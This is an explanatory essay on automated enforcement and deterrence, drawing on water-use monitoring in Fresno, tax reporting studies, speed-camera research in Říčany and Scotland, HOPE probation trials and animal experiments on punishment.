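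Burns (2024), in a later report with the same title, told the council that without automated fines the city had no effective way to enforce its water rules. The council set aside the request to restore the fines in October 2024, and again after Burns resubmitted it in December. The City of Fresno's *2025 Water Shortage Contingency Plan* (2026) still provides for monitoring meter readings, notices to heavy users and patrols. Fresno can therefore register almost every violation, but it no longer issues automated fines.

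### Wages, and income that nobody else reports

Income tax has had something close to automated detection for decades. In the United States, employers report each worker's pay to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, and the worker receives a copy of the report. IRS computers compare it with the worker's tax return. This third-party reporting makes a false wage figure easy to spot without an audit, but the system has nothing comparable for a plumber paid in cash.

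Taxpayers report wages and salaries with 99 per cent accuracy, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. For income with little or no third-party reporting, such as some business, farm and rental income, the net misreporting rate is about 55 per cent. This rate is the amount people wrongly leave out, minus any overstatements, as a share of what they should have reported. For income that a payer reports without withholding tax, such as interest and dividends, the rate is about 6 per cent, close to the rate for wages. These figures come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. The IRS had planned to publish new estimates in the autumn of 2025 but has delayed them.

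Deterrence explains only part of the 99 per cent. American employers also deduct tax from wages before paying workers and send it to the government, which makes evasion difficult, much as an alcohol interlock makes drunk driving difficult. The IRS finds that compliance is higher when third parties report the income and higher still when they also withhold the tax.

A more serious objection is that cautious, honest people may prefer salaried jobs to running their own businesses, so that the gap between 1 and 55 per cent reflects their character and not how their income is reported. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested this in Denmark with a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and left the other half unaudited. The auditors could then compare income that third parties had reported with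 income that taxpayers had reported themselves, often on the same person's return.

Danish taxpayers evaded tax on about 0.3 per cent of the income that third parties reported and about 42 per cent of self-reported income. Having self-reported income predicted evasion much better than personal characteristics such as sex or marital status did. The same taxpayers were scrupulous about one kind of income and careless or dishonest about the other, so differences in character cannot explain much of the gap. Third parties reported about 95 per cent of Danish income, so Denmark lost little tax to evasion overall.

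The following year, the Danish team also raised the perceived risk directly by having the tax authority send randomly chosen taxpayers letters that threatened an audit. Some letters put the chance of an audit at 50 per cent and others said it was certain. Taxpayers who received a letter reported more of their own income, and the threat of a certain audit had the larger effect. Unlike the Fresno trial, this experiment varied the probability in the middle and upper part of the range, and people still responded to the increase from 50 per cent to certainty. But it measured the response to a threat about one coming return, not to years of certain audits.

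### Moving the offence to where nobody looks

Fresno residents' water use in forbidden hours fell by about 8 per cent in August and September. Their use in permitted hours did not change, so they were not evading the meters by switching to other hours. Many other people have shifted their behaviour under monitoring, particularly when the system checks one part of an activity but not a close substitute.

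Companies pay tax on their profit, which is revenue minus costs. Ecuador's tax authority could estimate some companies' revenue from third-party records but could not check their costs nearly as well. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied companies that the authority wrote to because their declared revenue was lower than those records suggested. The companies that amended their returns raised their declared revenue, and they matched the authority's estimate when the letter stated it. But they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue.

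If a company admits to another $100,000 of revenue but also adds $96,000 of costs, its taxable profit rises by $4,000. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, it owes another $1,000, instead of the $25,000 it would owe if it had added only the revenue. Enforcement has then succeeded almost completely in getting revenue declared but has raised very little tax.

Offenders can also shift their violations to times when no one is checking. Some American air-quality monitors take a reading only one day in six, on a published schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite data to show that the air near these monitors is dirtier on the days when they are off. *Slippery Fish* (2021) describes a randomised trial in Chile in which inspectors audited vendors of illegal fish, while undercover shoppers checked daily what the vendors sold. Audits worked less well when they were predictable or very frequent,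 because the vendors learned to exploit loopholes. A campaign to inform consumers was almost as cost-effective as the inspections.

Vendors in Chile learned something about how inspectors worked from each inspection, and they still had ways to evade the inspectors. That is why this finding seems to contradict the principle that certainty deters. When checks have a gap, people may simply find it sooner if the checks are more frequent. A camera that watches a single point on a road has such a gap, since drivers can brake before it and speed up afterwards.

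Average-speed cameras close much of that gap, because drivers can't avoid detection by braking only at the camera. *Effects of Average Speed Enforcement on Speed Compliance and Crashes* (Soole, Watson and Fleiter, 2013) reviewed the international research and found high compliance, especially a fall in extreme speeding, and less of the sudden braking and accelerating that occurs around single cameras. The review drew on unpublished reports as well as journal articles, and the quality of the evidence varies.

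In 2014, Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, installed average-speed cameras on the A9, a long road through the Highlands. It reported that the share of vehicles over the limit then fell from about one in three to about one in fifteen. That is a drop of roughly four fifths, compared with a quarter for Fresno's sprinklers. The government raised the limit for heavy lorries on parts of the road at the same time, which may account for some of the fall.

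Drivers can still leave the monitored stretch and speed elsewhere, but a motorway offers few alternative routes, and speeding later does not recover the time lost. A company can hide profit more easily, because it only has to report higher costs on its tax return.

### What separates near-total compliance from the rest

The change in behaviour is a better basis for comparing these cases than the level of compliance, because the level depends on how one measures it. Fresno's average household broke the rule in under 1 per cent of forbidden hours, even when inspectors enforced it, yet half of all households broke it every month. Danish taxpayers and drivers on the A9 came closest to full compliance of the people studied here, Fresno's households changed only modestly, and the Ecuadorian companies complied only on paper.

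Gaps in coverage explain the Ecuadorian result and much of the American one. Enforcing a rule about profit requires reliable information on both revenue and costs, and enforcing a rule about income requires information on every source of it. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommends that the IRS expand third-party reporting, especially for the self-employed, who account for the largest share of individual underreporting. This implies that automated enforcement may achieve little by watching more of one activity until its substitutes are watched too. AI could supply some of the missing information, for instance by reading invoices and comparing a company's claimed costs with its suppliers' sales, but governments would have to look into far more of people's affairs.

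Gaps in coverage do not explain the Fresno result, because the meters recorded almost everything and few people moved their watering elsewhere. One difference from Denmark is what happens by default. A Danish employee receives a tax return with the wage already filled in, so cheating means deliberately changing a figure the tax authority knows. A Fresno household with a badly set timer breaks the rule by doing nothing, and has to learn about the problem and reprogram the timer to stop. Certain detection probably works better against deliberate violations than against neglect, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

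Another difference is whether each violation costs the offender more than it brings. A worker who leaves out wages will normally have to pay the missing tax, and perhaps a penalty, and so gains nothing. A driver on an average-speed road risks a new fine on each journey. In Fresno, the first violation carried no fine, and neither did any others in the same month. The trial therefore tested near-certain detection with rather weak punishment. It did not show how households would have responded to a small fine for each night they broke the rules, which would also have led to many more letters and more angry calls.

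Cameras that detect phone use and unworn seat belts share features with both groups. Picking up a phone is a decision, like falsifying a return, and a driver can stop at once without any equipment. Forgetting a seat belt is closer to the unattended timer. Most of these cameras watch a single point, which limits their effect as it does for ordinary speed cameras. Evidence from average-speed roads suggests that phone use would fall much more if the cameras moved often or covered most of a driver's usual route, but that evidence concerns a different offence and comes mostly from roads with few ways around the cameras.

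## Whether faster punishment deters more

Automated enforcement can make punishment faster as well as more certain. Fresno mailed its letters within days of a violation. *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) mentions police tests in Dubai and Abu Dhabi of systems that text drivers within minutes of a speeding or red-light offence. A system that took the fine straight from a driver's bank account could punish within seconds.

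Many policymakers have shared Beccaria's and Bentham's belief in prompt punishment. Crime control was one motive for the US Speedy Trial Act of 1974, and British governments published plans for swifter justice in 2004 and 2012. Academics tend to agree. Dušek and Traxler surveyed economists and criminologists who had published on crime in leading journals, and 48 per cent thought that speed played a major role in deterring people from reoffending, while 24 per cent thought it played a minor role. Yet 35 per cent knew of no evidence, and another 22 per cent called the evidence scarce.

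The older evidence is hard to interpret. Pellegrina found more crime in Italian regions with slower courts, but those regions' governments may have had other weaknesses too. A Czech reform that shortened criminal procedure had weak effects on burglary and embezzlement. Andersen found that young offenders in Denmark reoffended more after a change shortened their wait between charge and prison, but they were probably also younger when released, which could explain the result. In a laboratory experiment by Buckenmaier and colleagues, immediate punishment and the most delayed punishment worked equally well. Speed cameras in a Czech town later allowed a much cleaner test.

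### How one ticket changes driving

In 2014, Říčany, a town of 16,000 people just outside Prague, installed cameras on five commuter roads to measure cars' average speed over several hundred metres. The cameras record every car, speeding or not, so researchers could follow 1.3 million cars through 26 million rides up to 2018. In most studies of reoffending, researchers learn of a new offence only if the police catch the person again.

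The speed limit was 50 km/h on four of the roads and 40 km/h on the other. The police ticketed only cars going at least 14 km/h over the limit, and they never published this threshold. Because of it, only 0.3 per cent of all rides led to a ticket, although 13.5 per cent broke the limit. Speeding was almost certain to be detected, but only about 2 per cent of speeding rides were punished. Above the threshold, a ticket was nearly certain.

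The fine was 900 crowns (about $40) for driving up to 23 km/h over the limit and 1,900 crowns (about $85) above that. It did not rise for repeat offenders, insurers were not told about it, and the owners of the cars very rarely lost licence points. A ticket therefore did not change the penalty for the next offence. Under Becker's choice rule, a perfectly informed driver would pay the fine and keep driving as before, so a change in driving would suggest that the ticket had changed the driver's beliefs about enforcement.

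In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2020) compared cars whose highest speed over four months was just above the 14 km/h threshold with cars just below it. Drivers did not know the threshold and could hardly have controlled their average speed so exactly, so the two groups should have differed only in who got a ticket. Over the next four months, a ticket reduced the share of rides over the limit by 9.5 percentage points, or 32 per cent. It also cut the share of rides fast enough for another ticket by 70 per cent, from 0.7 to 0.2 per cent, and lowered average speed by about 1.5 km/h.

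Drivers slowed down as soon as the ticket arrived and were still driving more slowly two years later. They also slowed down at the town's other cameras, and the researchers found no sign that they sped up elsewhere to make up the time. Cars travelling behind them slowed too, at least partly because they were stuck behind a slower car. The data identify cars rather than drivers, so the effect on the person who opened the letter may be larger than the measured effect.

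The same method, applied at 23 km/h over the limit, measures the effect of a larger fine. On average, drivers who paid more than twice as much did not slow down significantly more. The comparison uses about 16,000 cars, against 225,000 at the lower threshold, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The higher fine did have a clear effect on rides where conditions favoured speeding. The journal version, Dušek and Traxler (2022), describes the additional effect as small and imprecisely estimated, which matches the weak effect of fine levels in Fresno.

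### Tickets sent after two days and after three months

In the first year, the time Říčany took to send tickets varied widely for reasons unrelated to the drivers. Each camera needed separate approval from the national police, and the approvals arrived between October and December 2014. In March 2015 a fifth camera produced far more tickets than the office could handle, and the median delay rose from 5 days to 90. Dušek and Traxler used this backlog to study long delays. They compared tickets from the same month and controlled for differences between cameras, but the delays were not randomly assigned.

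An experiment tested the effect of short delays. From October 2015 to January 2017 the office's software put each day's offences in random order, and one staff member worked on about a third of the most recent cases. About 30 per cent of the 11,250 tickets in this period therefore went out within four days of the offence, and nearly all the others within four weeks.

The speed of ticketing made almost no difference to later driving. In the randomised period, tickets sent after 5 to 14 days reduced the share of rides over the limit by 8.2 percentage points, about a third. Tickets sent within four days reduced it by 0.4 points more, a difference that could easily be chance. Average driving speed fell slightly less after the swift tickets. During the backlog, tickets cut the speeding rate by about 11 points, and the effect of those that arrived one, two or three months late was within about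 half a point of the effect of the others. The few swift tickets from that year seemed to work slightly better, but they were under 6 per cent of the total and the result weakened under further checks.

Given the experiment's margin of error, swift tickets reduced the speeding rate by at most about 1.6 percentage points more than ordinary tickets did. This contradicts the scholars Dušek and Traxler surveyed, who on average had predicted an extra 5.6 points. The table compares the scholars' average predictions with the results. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, from tickets sent at ordinary speed. The results for swift tickets come from the randomised period and those for late tickets from the backlog.

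| Ticket and outcome | Experts' prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within 4 days: extra fall in speeding rate | 5.6 | 0.4 (not significant) |
| After 4 to 8 weeks: extra fall in speeding rate | −3.4 | 0.1 (not significant) |
| Within 4 days: change in on-time payment | +0.6 | +1.0 (not significant) |
| After 4 to 8 weeks: change in on-time payment | −12.4 | −5.3 |

The scholars predicted payment much better. Their average prediction for late tickets was too pessimistic, but their median prediction, a 5-point drop in on-time payment, was almost exactly right. Owners had 15 days from delivery to pay, and missing the deadline could raise the bill to 5,000 crowns (about $220). During the backlog, 72 per cent of owners paid on time if the office sent the ticket between five days and four weeks after the offence. The share was 5 to 7 points lower for longer delays. By comparison, *Fines, nonpayment,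 and revenues* (Traxler and Dušek, 2025) finds that a fine 10 per cent higher lowers on-time payment by 1.2 points.

This payment result comes from the backlog, so it is weaker evidence than the result on speeding. Under 3 per cent of tickets in the randomised period waited more than four weeks, too few to test the effect of long delays. Owners in that period were 4.2 percentage points more likely to pay on time if the office sent the ticket the day after the offence. This is some evidence that very fast ticketing helps, but it falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Bucerius Law School's *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, the announcement of a lecture by Dušek in June 2026, lists the same findings on driving and payment.

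### Why the delay hardly mattered

Dušek and Traxler explain both results by what people learn from a ticket. Before the first one, a driver has only a vague idea of whether anyone enforces the limit on a given road. The ticket shows that someone does, whether it arrives on the third day or in the third month. But people learn little from the ticket alone about whether the authority will pursue an unpaid fine. An owner whose ticket arrives three months after the offence may reasonably conclude that the office is disorganised and that they can probably get away with not paying.

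Owners may have paid late for other reasons. The authority had only one year to collect a fine, so they might have hoped to avoid paying by waiting until the year was over. In that case payment should have fallen steadily as delays grew longer, but it dropped after about three weeks and then stayed level. Owners may also have resented a late letter or forgotten the journey, and the data cannot rule out either.

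Drivers learned only roughly how the system worked. If they had understood it exactly, they would have settled at 13 km/h over the limit, but most slowed to just below the legal limit, as though any speeding might now bring a fine. The exception was people who later got a second ticket, who had slowed only a little after the first. Beccaria argued that delay weakens the mental link between crime and punishment. A speeding ticket gives the date, time and place of the offence, which probably restores that link however long the letter takes.

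Delay can also weaken a penalty because people give distant costs less weight, as with long prison sentences. In Dušek and Traxler's model, a driver expects a ticket to arrive in the next period with probability *q*, and otherwise one period later. The expected fine then counts in the driver's decision with the weight

*βδ[q(1 − δ) + δ]*

Here *δ* is the share of a cost's weight that remains after one more period of waiting, and *β* is an extra discount that people may apply to anything that does not happen immediately. The weight is *βδ* if every ticket arrives promptly (*q* = 1) and *βδ²* if every ticket arrives late (*q* = 0), so delay multiplies the weight by *δ*.

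If a period is one month and the driver counts a loss a year away as 80 per cent as bad as the same loss today, then *δ* is about 0.98, and a £100 fine that comes a month late deters as much as a prompt fine of £98. The delay would reduce the fine's deterrent effect by a fifth only if the driver counted a loss a year away as 7 per cent as bad as the same loss today. Some research finds that criminals discount the future heavily, but Říčany's drivers evidently did not discount it enough for the delay to have a visible effect.

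In the model, the discount *β* applies equally to a fine next week and a fine next month. It would stop applying only if the penalty arrived while the driver was still enjoying the speed. So for people with a strong bias towards the present, a penalty within seconds might deter noticeably more than one the next day, even though a fine the next day would deter no more than one the next month. The Czech cameras cannot test this, because even the fastest tickets were sent a day after the offence and then typically took three days to arrive. Experiments on animals and children often measure delays in seconds, but their settings are very different from traffic enforcement.

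### Swift and certain punishment on probation

The best-known attempt to deter people through faster punishment involved people on probation, who stay out of prison on condition that they obey certain rules. Probation officers in Honolulu often had more than 180 clients each, and they typically let violations such as failed drug tests pile up before asking a court to revoke probation, which could mean years in prison. In 2004 Judge Steven Alm started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, with 34 probationers. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, justify the approach partly by citing the political scientist James Q. Wilson's observation that parents do not discipline a child by announcing a 50-50 chance of being grounded nine months from now.

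A judge first warned each HOPE probationer in open court that every violation would lead to jail. The National Institute of Justice's *"Swift and Certain" Sanctions in Probation Are Highly Effective* (2012) describes the routine that followed. Each probationer was assigned a colour and called a hotline every morning to hear which colour had been chosen. Those with that colour had to come in for a drug test before 2 p.m. Anyone who failed was taken into custody immediately, saw a judge within 72 hours, and usually spent a few days in jail before returning to probation. Under the old system, probationers sometimes knew the date of a drug test a month ahead.

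Hawken and Kleiman evaluated HOPE in a randomised trial that began in October 2007. They assigned 330 probationers to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation. After a year, 21 per cent of the HOPE group had a new arrest, compared with 47 per cent of the ordinary probation group. On average, 13 per cent of a HOPE probationer's drug tests were positive, against 46 per cent in the other group. HOPE probationers received an average of 138 days of incarceration, and the others received 267. Judges at first gave jail terms of different lengths for similar violations, but later violations did not depend on the length of the term.

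By 2015, agencies in 21 states had adopted HOPE or something like it. The longer-term results were less impressive. *HOPE II* (Hawken, Kulick and colleagues, 2016) followed the same people for 76 months and found an average of 0.91 new charges per person in the HOPE group and 1.12 in the other group. Most of the difference came from drug charges. The gap in returns to prison lasted better, with 13 per cent of the HOPE group returning against 27 per cent of the other. In one survey, 38 probationers overestimated the certainty of punishment, and so did their officers, but by less.

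A much larger trial then did not reproduce the main result. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues randomly assigned 1,504 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation (*Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, 2018).

| Outcome | Hawaii, HOPE | Hawaii, ordinary | Four states, HOPE | Four states, ordinary |
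|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |

Similar shares of probationers were also convicted of new crimes, 28 per cent under HOPE and 26 per cent under ordinary probation. According to CrimeSolutions, the National Institute of Justice's register of programme evaluations, HOPE probationers had more new convictions per person, 0.50 against 0.3. The institute's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports that 30 per cent of HOPE probationers missed a visit to their officer, compared with 44 per cent of the others. They also failed fewer of the researchers' own drug tests. But officers tested HOPE probationers more than five times as often and recorded more than twice as many drug violations, and the HOPE group spent more days in jail. The programme cost more than ordinary probation,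 and the institute now rates it "No Effects".

Lattimore and colleagues judged the implementation good to excellent, so poor implementation does not explain the failure. The sites had the most trouble holding hearings within three days, but they held three quarters of them within a week. A likelier explanation is that ordinary probation at two of the sites rarely ended in revocation, which left little to improve. In at least two sites, revocation could mean only about 90 days in prison, while Judge Alm's standard warning in Hawaii mentioned 5, 10 or 20 years. Some of HOPE's effect in Hawaii may have come from the threat of a long sentence and not from the short, quick one. The results elsewhere are mixed. Cowell, Barnosky and colleagues (2018), in *Economic Evaluation of the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, cite an evaluation in Washington State that found less incarceration and less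 reoffending under a similar programme.

South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme applies the same idea to alcohol. People arrested for drink-driving or other alcohol-related offences take a breath test twice a day or wear a bracelet that detects alcohol through the skin. Those who fail or skip a test usually spend a day or two in jail. *Efficacy of Frequent Monitoring With Swift, Certain, and Modest Sanctions for Violations* (Kilmer, Nicosia and colleagues, 2013) compared counties before and after they adopted the programme, which had more than 17,000 participants between 2005 and 2010. After adoption, arrests fell by 12 per cent for repeat drink-driving and by 9 per cent for domestic violence, while the evidence on road crashes was mixed. Counties chose when to join, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it measures effects on whole counties and not only on participants.

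Neither programme isolates the effect of speed, because both changed several things at once. HOPE made drug tests more frequent and unpredictable, which raised the certainty of detection. It also made jail more likely after each violation, replaced occasional long sentences with short ones, added a warning from a judge, and sent repeat offenders to treatment. Dušek and Traxler make this objection to HOPE and say it also applies to 24/7 Sobriety. For the same reason, the failure in four states does not prove that speed is useless. To measure the effect of speed, a court would have to randomly assign people to two groups with the same tests and jail terms, and make one group wait six weeks before going to jail.

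### What instant punishment can add

The clearest benefit of faster punishment is that people stop offending sooner. Suppose a commuter passes the Říčany cameras ten times a week and a ticket cuts the share of rides over the limit by 8.2 points, as in the experiment. The ticket then prevents about 0.8 illegal rides a week, or roughly 85 over two years. Sending it four weeks later would allow about three more illegal rides, a loss of about 4 per cent of that total. This is a small loss for mild speeding, but it would be serious for an offence such as drink-driving, where a single further violation can kill someone.

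Speed matters more when people do not know that they are breaking a rule, as with Fresno's sprinkler timers. A driver who has not noticed a new camera can be fined every working day for weeks before the first notice arrives. Prompt notice stops such offences early and spares offenders further fines from which they would learn nothing new. A message can also tell people that they are breaking the rule without fining them.

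The other measured benefit is a modest increase in on-time payment. Sending tickets within a month, rather than later, appears to raise the share of owners who pay on time by 5 to 7 percentage points, and sending them the next day may add a few more. This benefit would not matter if fines were deducted automatically from bank accounts, because owners would no longer decide whether to pay.

The Czech results give no reason to expect that faster fines have a stronger or longer-lasting effect, at least for delays between a day and three months. They concern specific deterrence, meaning the effect on drivers who had already received a ticket. It is unknown whether a reputation for instant fines would deter people who have never been fined. The effect of delay may also differ for crimes in which, unlike speeding, witnesses' memories fade during the delay or offenders spend the time dreading arrest.

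Punishing people within seconds also has drawbacks. Dušek and Traxler point out that a text message about a fine can distract someone who is still driving. An instant penalty also leaves no time for anyone to check the evidence. In Říčany, a police officer verified every violation before the office sent a ticket, and the fastest tickets still went out the next day, so all the benefits of speed measured there were achieved with a person reviewing each case.

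## How people and animals learn from punishment

Drivers ticketed in Říčany evidently learned something, because they drove more slowly for at least two years. How quickly the ticket arrived made little difference. Psychologists have studied how punishment teaches since the early twentieth century, mostly by giving electric shocks to rats and pigeons. Their experiments are relevant to automated enforcement because researchers in a laboratory can punish every offence, then stop and record what the animal does next.

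The basic process is aversive conditioning, in which an animal does something less often after an unpleasant event follows it. Eder (2017), in *Shocking action*, traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, whose "law of effect" held that an act loses strength when an "annoying state of affairs" comes after it. In this research, an event counts as punishment only if the act becomes rarer, so a fine that leaves speeding unchanged is a sanction but not a punishment.

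Deterrence by threat, unlike learning from punishment, doesn't require experiencing the penalty. A driver who has never paid a fine can read a warning sign and slow down, but a rat can't learn about a penalty by reading. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, also distinguish punishment from two similar kinds of learning. In fear conditioning, an animal learns that a shock follows a signal regardless of what the animal does. In avoidance learning, it learns to do something that prevents the shock.

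Solomon's *Punishment* (1964) illustrates the difference between learning to act and learning not to act with a rat in a six-foot alley. If the floor gives a shock five seconds after the gate opens, the rat learns to run to the far end in time. If the rat has been running there for food and the experimenter replaces the food with shocks, it soon stays in the start box. Traffic fines involve both kinds of learning, because drivers have to stop holding phones and start wearing seat belts. Solomon thought the two kinds had much in common.

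### Strength, timing and frequency

In their classic 1966 review of these experiments, *Punishment*, Nathan Azrin and William Holz found that punishment suppresses an act most when it is strong, starts at full strength, and follows the act immediately and every time, and when the animal has another way to get what it wants.

Solomon's survey shows that the effect of punishment depends heavily on its strength. The weakest shocks only alert rats, cats and dogs, and may make them respond more. Somewhat stronger shocks suppress the punished act for a while, but it then returns completely. With still stronger shocks, some of the reduction lasts, and the strongest, at around 4 milliamperes, can end the act for good. Experimenters who used different strengths therefore reached opposite conclusions about whether punishment works.

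The effect of mild punishment can also fade while the punishment continues. In *Recovery of responses during mild punishment* (1966), pigeons received a weak shock for pecking during one of two alternating periods. They pecked less in that period at first, but in time they pecked equally fast in both. The shock still had some effect. Once pecking stopped producing food, the birds stopped pecking sooner in the period with shocks. Drivers might similarly come to treat a small fixed fine as an ordinary cost of driving. In Fresno, water savings grew from July to September instead of fading, but three months is a short time and the fines rose with each month of violation.

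Punishment suppresses behavior less when it starts mild and increases gradually. Azrin, Holz and Don Hake found that a sudden 80-volt shock stopped pigeons from pecking, but pigeons kept pecking at up to 130 volts when the shocks started weak and increased slowly. Many penalty schedules also increase gradually, from a warning to a small fine to a larger one. It makes sense to start with a mild penalty because a first offender may not know the rule. Also, no one has shown that people build up a tolerance to fines as pigeons do to shocks.

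Delay weakens punishment in animals, and Solomon reports the same pattern in several kinds of apparatus. A likely reason is that a rat does other things between the act and the shock, so it cannot tell which action caused the shock. A speeding ticket states the offence, which may be why Czech drivers learned as much from late tickets as from prompt ones.

Azrin, Holz and Hake trained pigeons to peck a key that delivered food at irregular intervals of a few minutes. They then gave a shock after a fixed number of pecks, varying that number from one to as many as a thousand. Pecking slowed most when every peck brought a shock, and less as shocks became rarer. Pear likewise writes in the textbook *Memory stimulus discrimination across time* that punishing every response suppresses behavior more than punishing only some responses.

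Intermittent punishment can fail for another reason, which an experiment with five college students brought out. The students worked for rewards, and some shocks were strong enough to stop them working altogether when every response brought one. For three of the five, the same shocks had no effect when they became due only at intervals, even with intervals that averaged less than a second. Only one student ever cut back partially, since cutting back hardly reduces the shocks on such a schedule. Suppose a shock becomes due ten seconds after the last one, and the next response collects it. At *r* responses a second, the average time between shocks is about

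*10 + 1/r seconds*

Someone who responds five times a second gets a shock every 10.2 seconds, and someone who responds once a second gets one every 11 seconds. Responding 80 per cent less often therefore avoids only 7 per cent of the shocks.

Fresno's limit of one notice a month gave households a similarly weak reason to cut down. They still cut down somewhat, so the students' all-or-nothing pattern did not fully apply to them.

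Punishment works much better when there is another route to the same reward. Solomon describes an experiment by Whiting and Mowrer, who rewarded animals for taking one path to food and then punished them for taking it. When the animals stopped using that path, the experimenters opened a new one with food at the end, and the animals never went back to the old one. According to Solomon, most experiments in which the punished behavior returned had offered no alternative, so a hungry animal had to risk punishment or starve.

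On this evidence, punishment should reduce phone use at the wheel more than it reduces speeding, though this comparison is untested. Drivers can legally get most of what a phone offers by using a cradle and voice commands or by pulling over, but they have no legal way to save the time that speeding saves.

### When the punishment stops

Punished behavior often returns once the punishment ends, which psychologists call recovery. In an experiment William Estes published in 1944, rats stopped receiving food for pressing a lever, and some of them also got shocks for pressing. The shocked rats gave up faster, but their pressing increased again after the shocks ended. Azrin and Holz suggested that the shock had signaled that no food was coming. Pear reports that the behavior can even rise above its original level before returning to it.

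Azrin and Holz also concluded that an act returns faster after punishment that followed every time than after punishment that followed only sometimes. The animal, they suggested, can tell more quickly that punishment has ended. If the chance of punishment is *p*, the probability of getting away with *n* violations in a row while the system is still running is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The table shows how many unpunished violations it takes for that probability to fall below 5 per cent, at which point a careful observer might conclude that enforcement had stopped.

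| Chance of punishment while the system runs | Unpunished violations needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

When punishment is near-certain, two unpunished violations are strong evidence that enforcement has stopped, which nobody could notice from experience alone under traditional policing. Compliance with a system of near-certain punishment may therefore depend on the system staying on.

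However, people who have stopped breaking a rule altogether are slower to start again after punishment ends, because they don't find out that it has ended, just as a rat that stays in the start box doesn't find out that the shocks have stopped. Their compliance could last a long time if they didn't hear about the change from others, but the shutdown of a public camera network usually makes the news.

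The human evidence fits the prediction but does not test it cleanly. In 2006 Scottsdale, Arizona, ran speed cameras on a stretch of urban freeway for nine months. Retting, Kyrychenko and McCartt (2008), in *Evaluation of Automated Speed Enforcement on Loop 101 Freeway in Scottsdale, Arizona*, found that the odds of a vehicle going at least 11 miles an hour over the limit fell by 88 per cent. Speeds rose again soon after the city suspended the cameras. Hu and Cicchino (2017), in *Effects of Turning On and Off Red Light Cameras on Fatal Crashes in Large U.S. Cities*, compared 14 American cities that ended their camera programmes with others that kept theirs. They found that the rate of fatal crashes caused by running a red light was about 30 per cent higher in the cities that ended them than it would have been with the cameras on.

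Alcohol interlocks show the sharpest reversal. A review by Elder and colleagues (2011), *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*, found that drivers with an interlock had about 67 per cent fewer new drink-driving arrests than similar drivers without one. After removal, the two groups had similar arrest rates. An interlock blocks the offence rather than punishing it, so this is not strictly recovery from punishment. But it checks every attempt to start the car, often for a year or more, and the arrest rates after removal show no sign that this created a lasting habit of driving sober.

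Police crackdowns, which catch only some offenders, sometimes reduce crime even after they end. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 of them in *Police Crackdowns* (1990). Fifteen seemed to reduce offending at first. The effect often faded during the crackdown, but in several cases some of it outlasted the extra policing. Sherman attributed this lasting effect to offenders not knowing whether the police had gone, and he recommended short crackdowns that move unpredictably from place to place. His findings fit those in animals, whose punished behavior returns more slowly after occasional punishment than after constant punishment. But crackdowns differ from camera networks in too many ways to settle whether occasional enforcement has a longer-lasting effect than constant enforcement, and nobody has randomly assigned towns to one or the other and then ended both.

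The lasting effect of the Říčany tickets is consistent with this, because the cameras stayed in place throughout the two years and drivers who sped again risked another fine.

Whether a punished behavior returns also depends on place. Rats that have learned not to press a lever in one chamber tend to start again in another. Similarly, some drivers brake for a speed camera and accelerate after it, although drivers ticketed in Říčany also slowed down at the town's other cameras.

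### Punishment that nobody can control

An animal can learn from punishment only if the punishment depends on what the animal does. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier tested what happens when it doesn't in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967). They strapped dogs into harnesses and gave them shocks. Some dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Others received shocks of matching length, but their panels did nothing. A day later, each dog went into a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Three quarters of the dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape on almost every trial. Dogs that had been able to stop them learned to jump as well as dogs that had not been shocked before.

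Seligman and Maier called the effect learned helplessness because they believed the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. Half a century later, they reversed this explanation. Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, argue from later brain research, mostly in rats, that passivity is the automatic reaction to long and severe distress, and that an animal can learn that it has control. The passivity arises from activity in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of brainstem cells that releases the chemical messenger serotonin. When an animal has control, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells, and the experience protects the animal the next time it is in distress.

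Some fines resemble the useless panel because people's efforts do not stop them. A household may keep getting notices because of a leaking pipe that it cannot find, or a car owner because of how someone else drives. Wrongful fines are the clearest example. The original theory suggests that such people may learn that complying is pointless. The revised theory suggests letting people see that their own change of behaviour ended the fines, perhaps with a message confirming a month without a violation. Both applications go far beyond the evidence. The dogs suffered dozens of strong shocks that they could not escape, and a few modest fines are unlikely to cause anything like their collapse. People may also stop trying simply because it is not worth the effort.

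### People who never find out what they did wrong

Even when punishment depends on what people do, many of them fail to notice how. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a computer game called Planets and Pirates. Players clicked on two planets, and each click on either had a 50 per cent chance of earning points. After six minutes the pirates arrived. One in five clicks on one of the planets now brought up a particular spaceship, and the player then lost 20 per cent of their points. The other planet sent out a different, harmless ship. Players could keep earning and lose nothing by clicking only on the safe planet.

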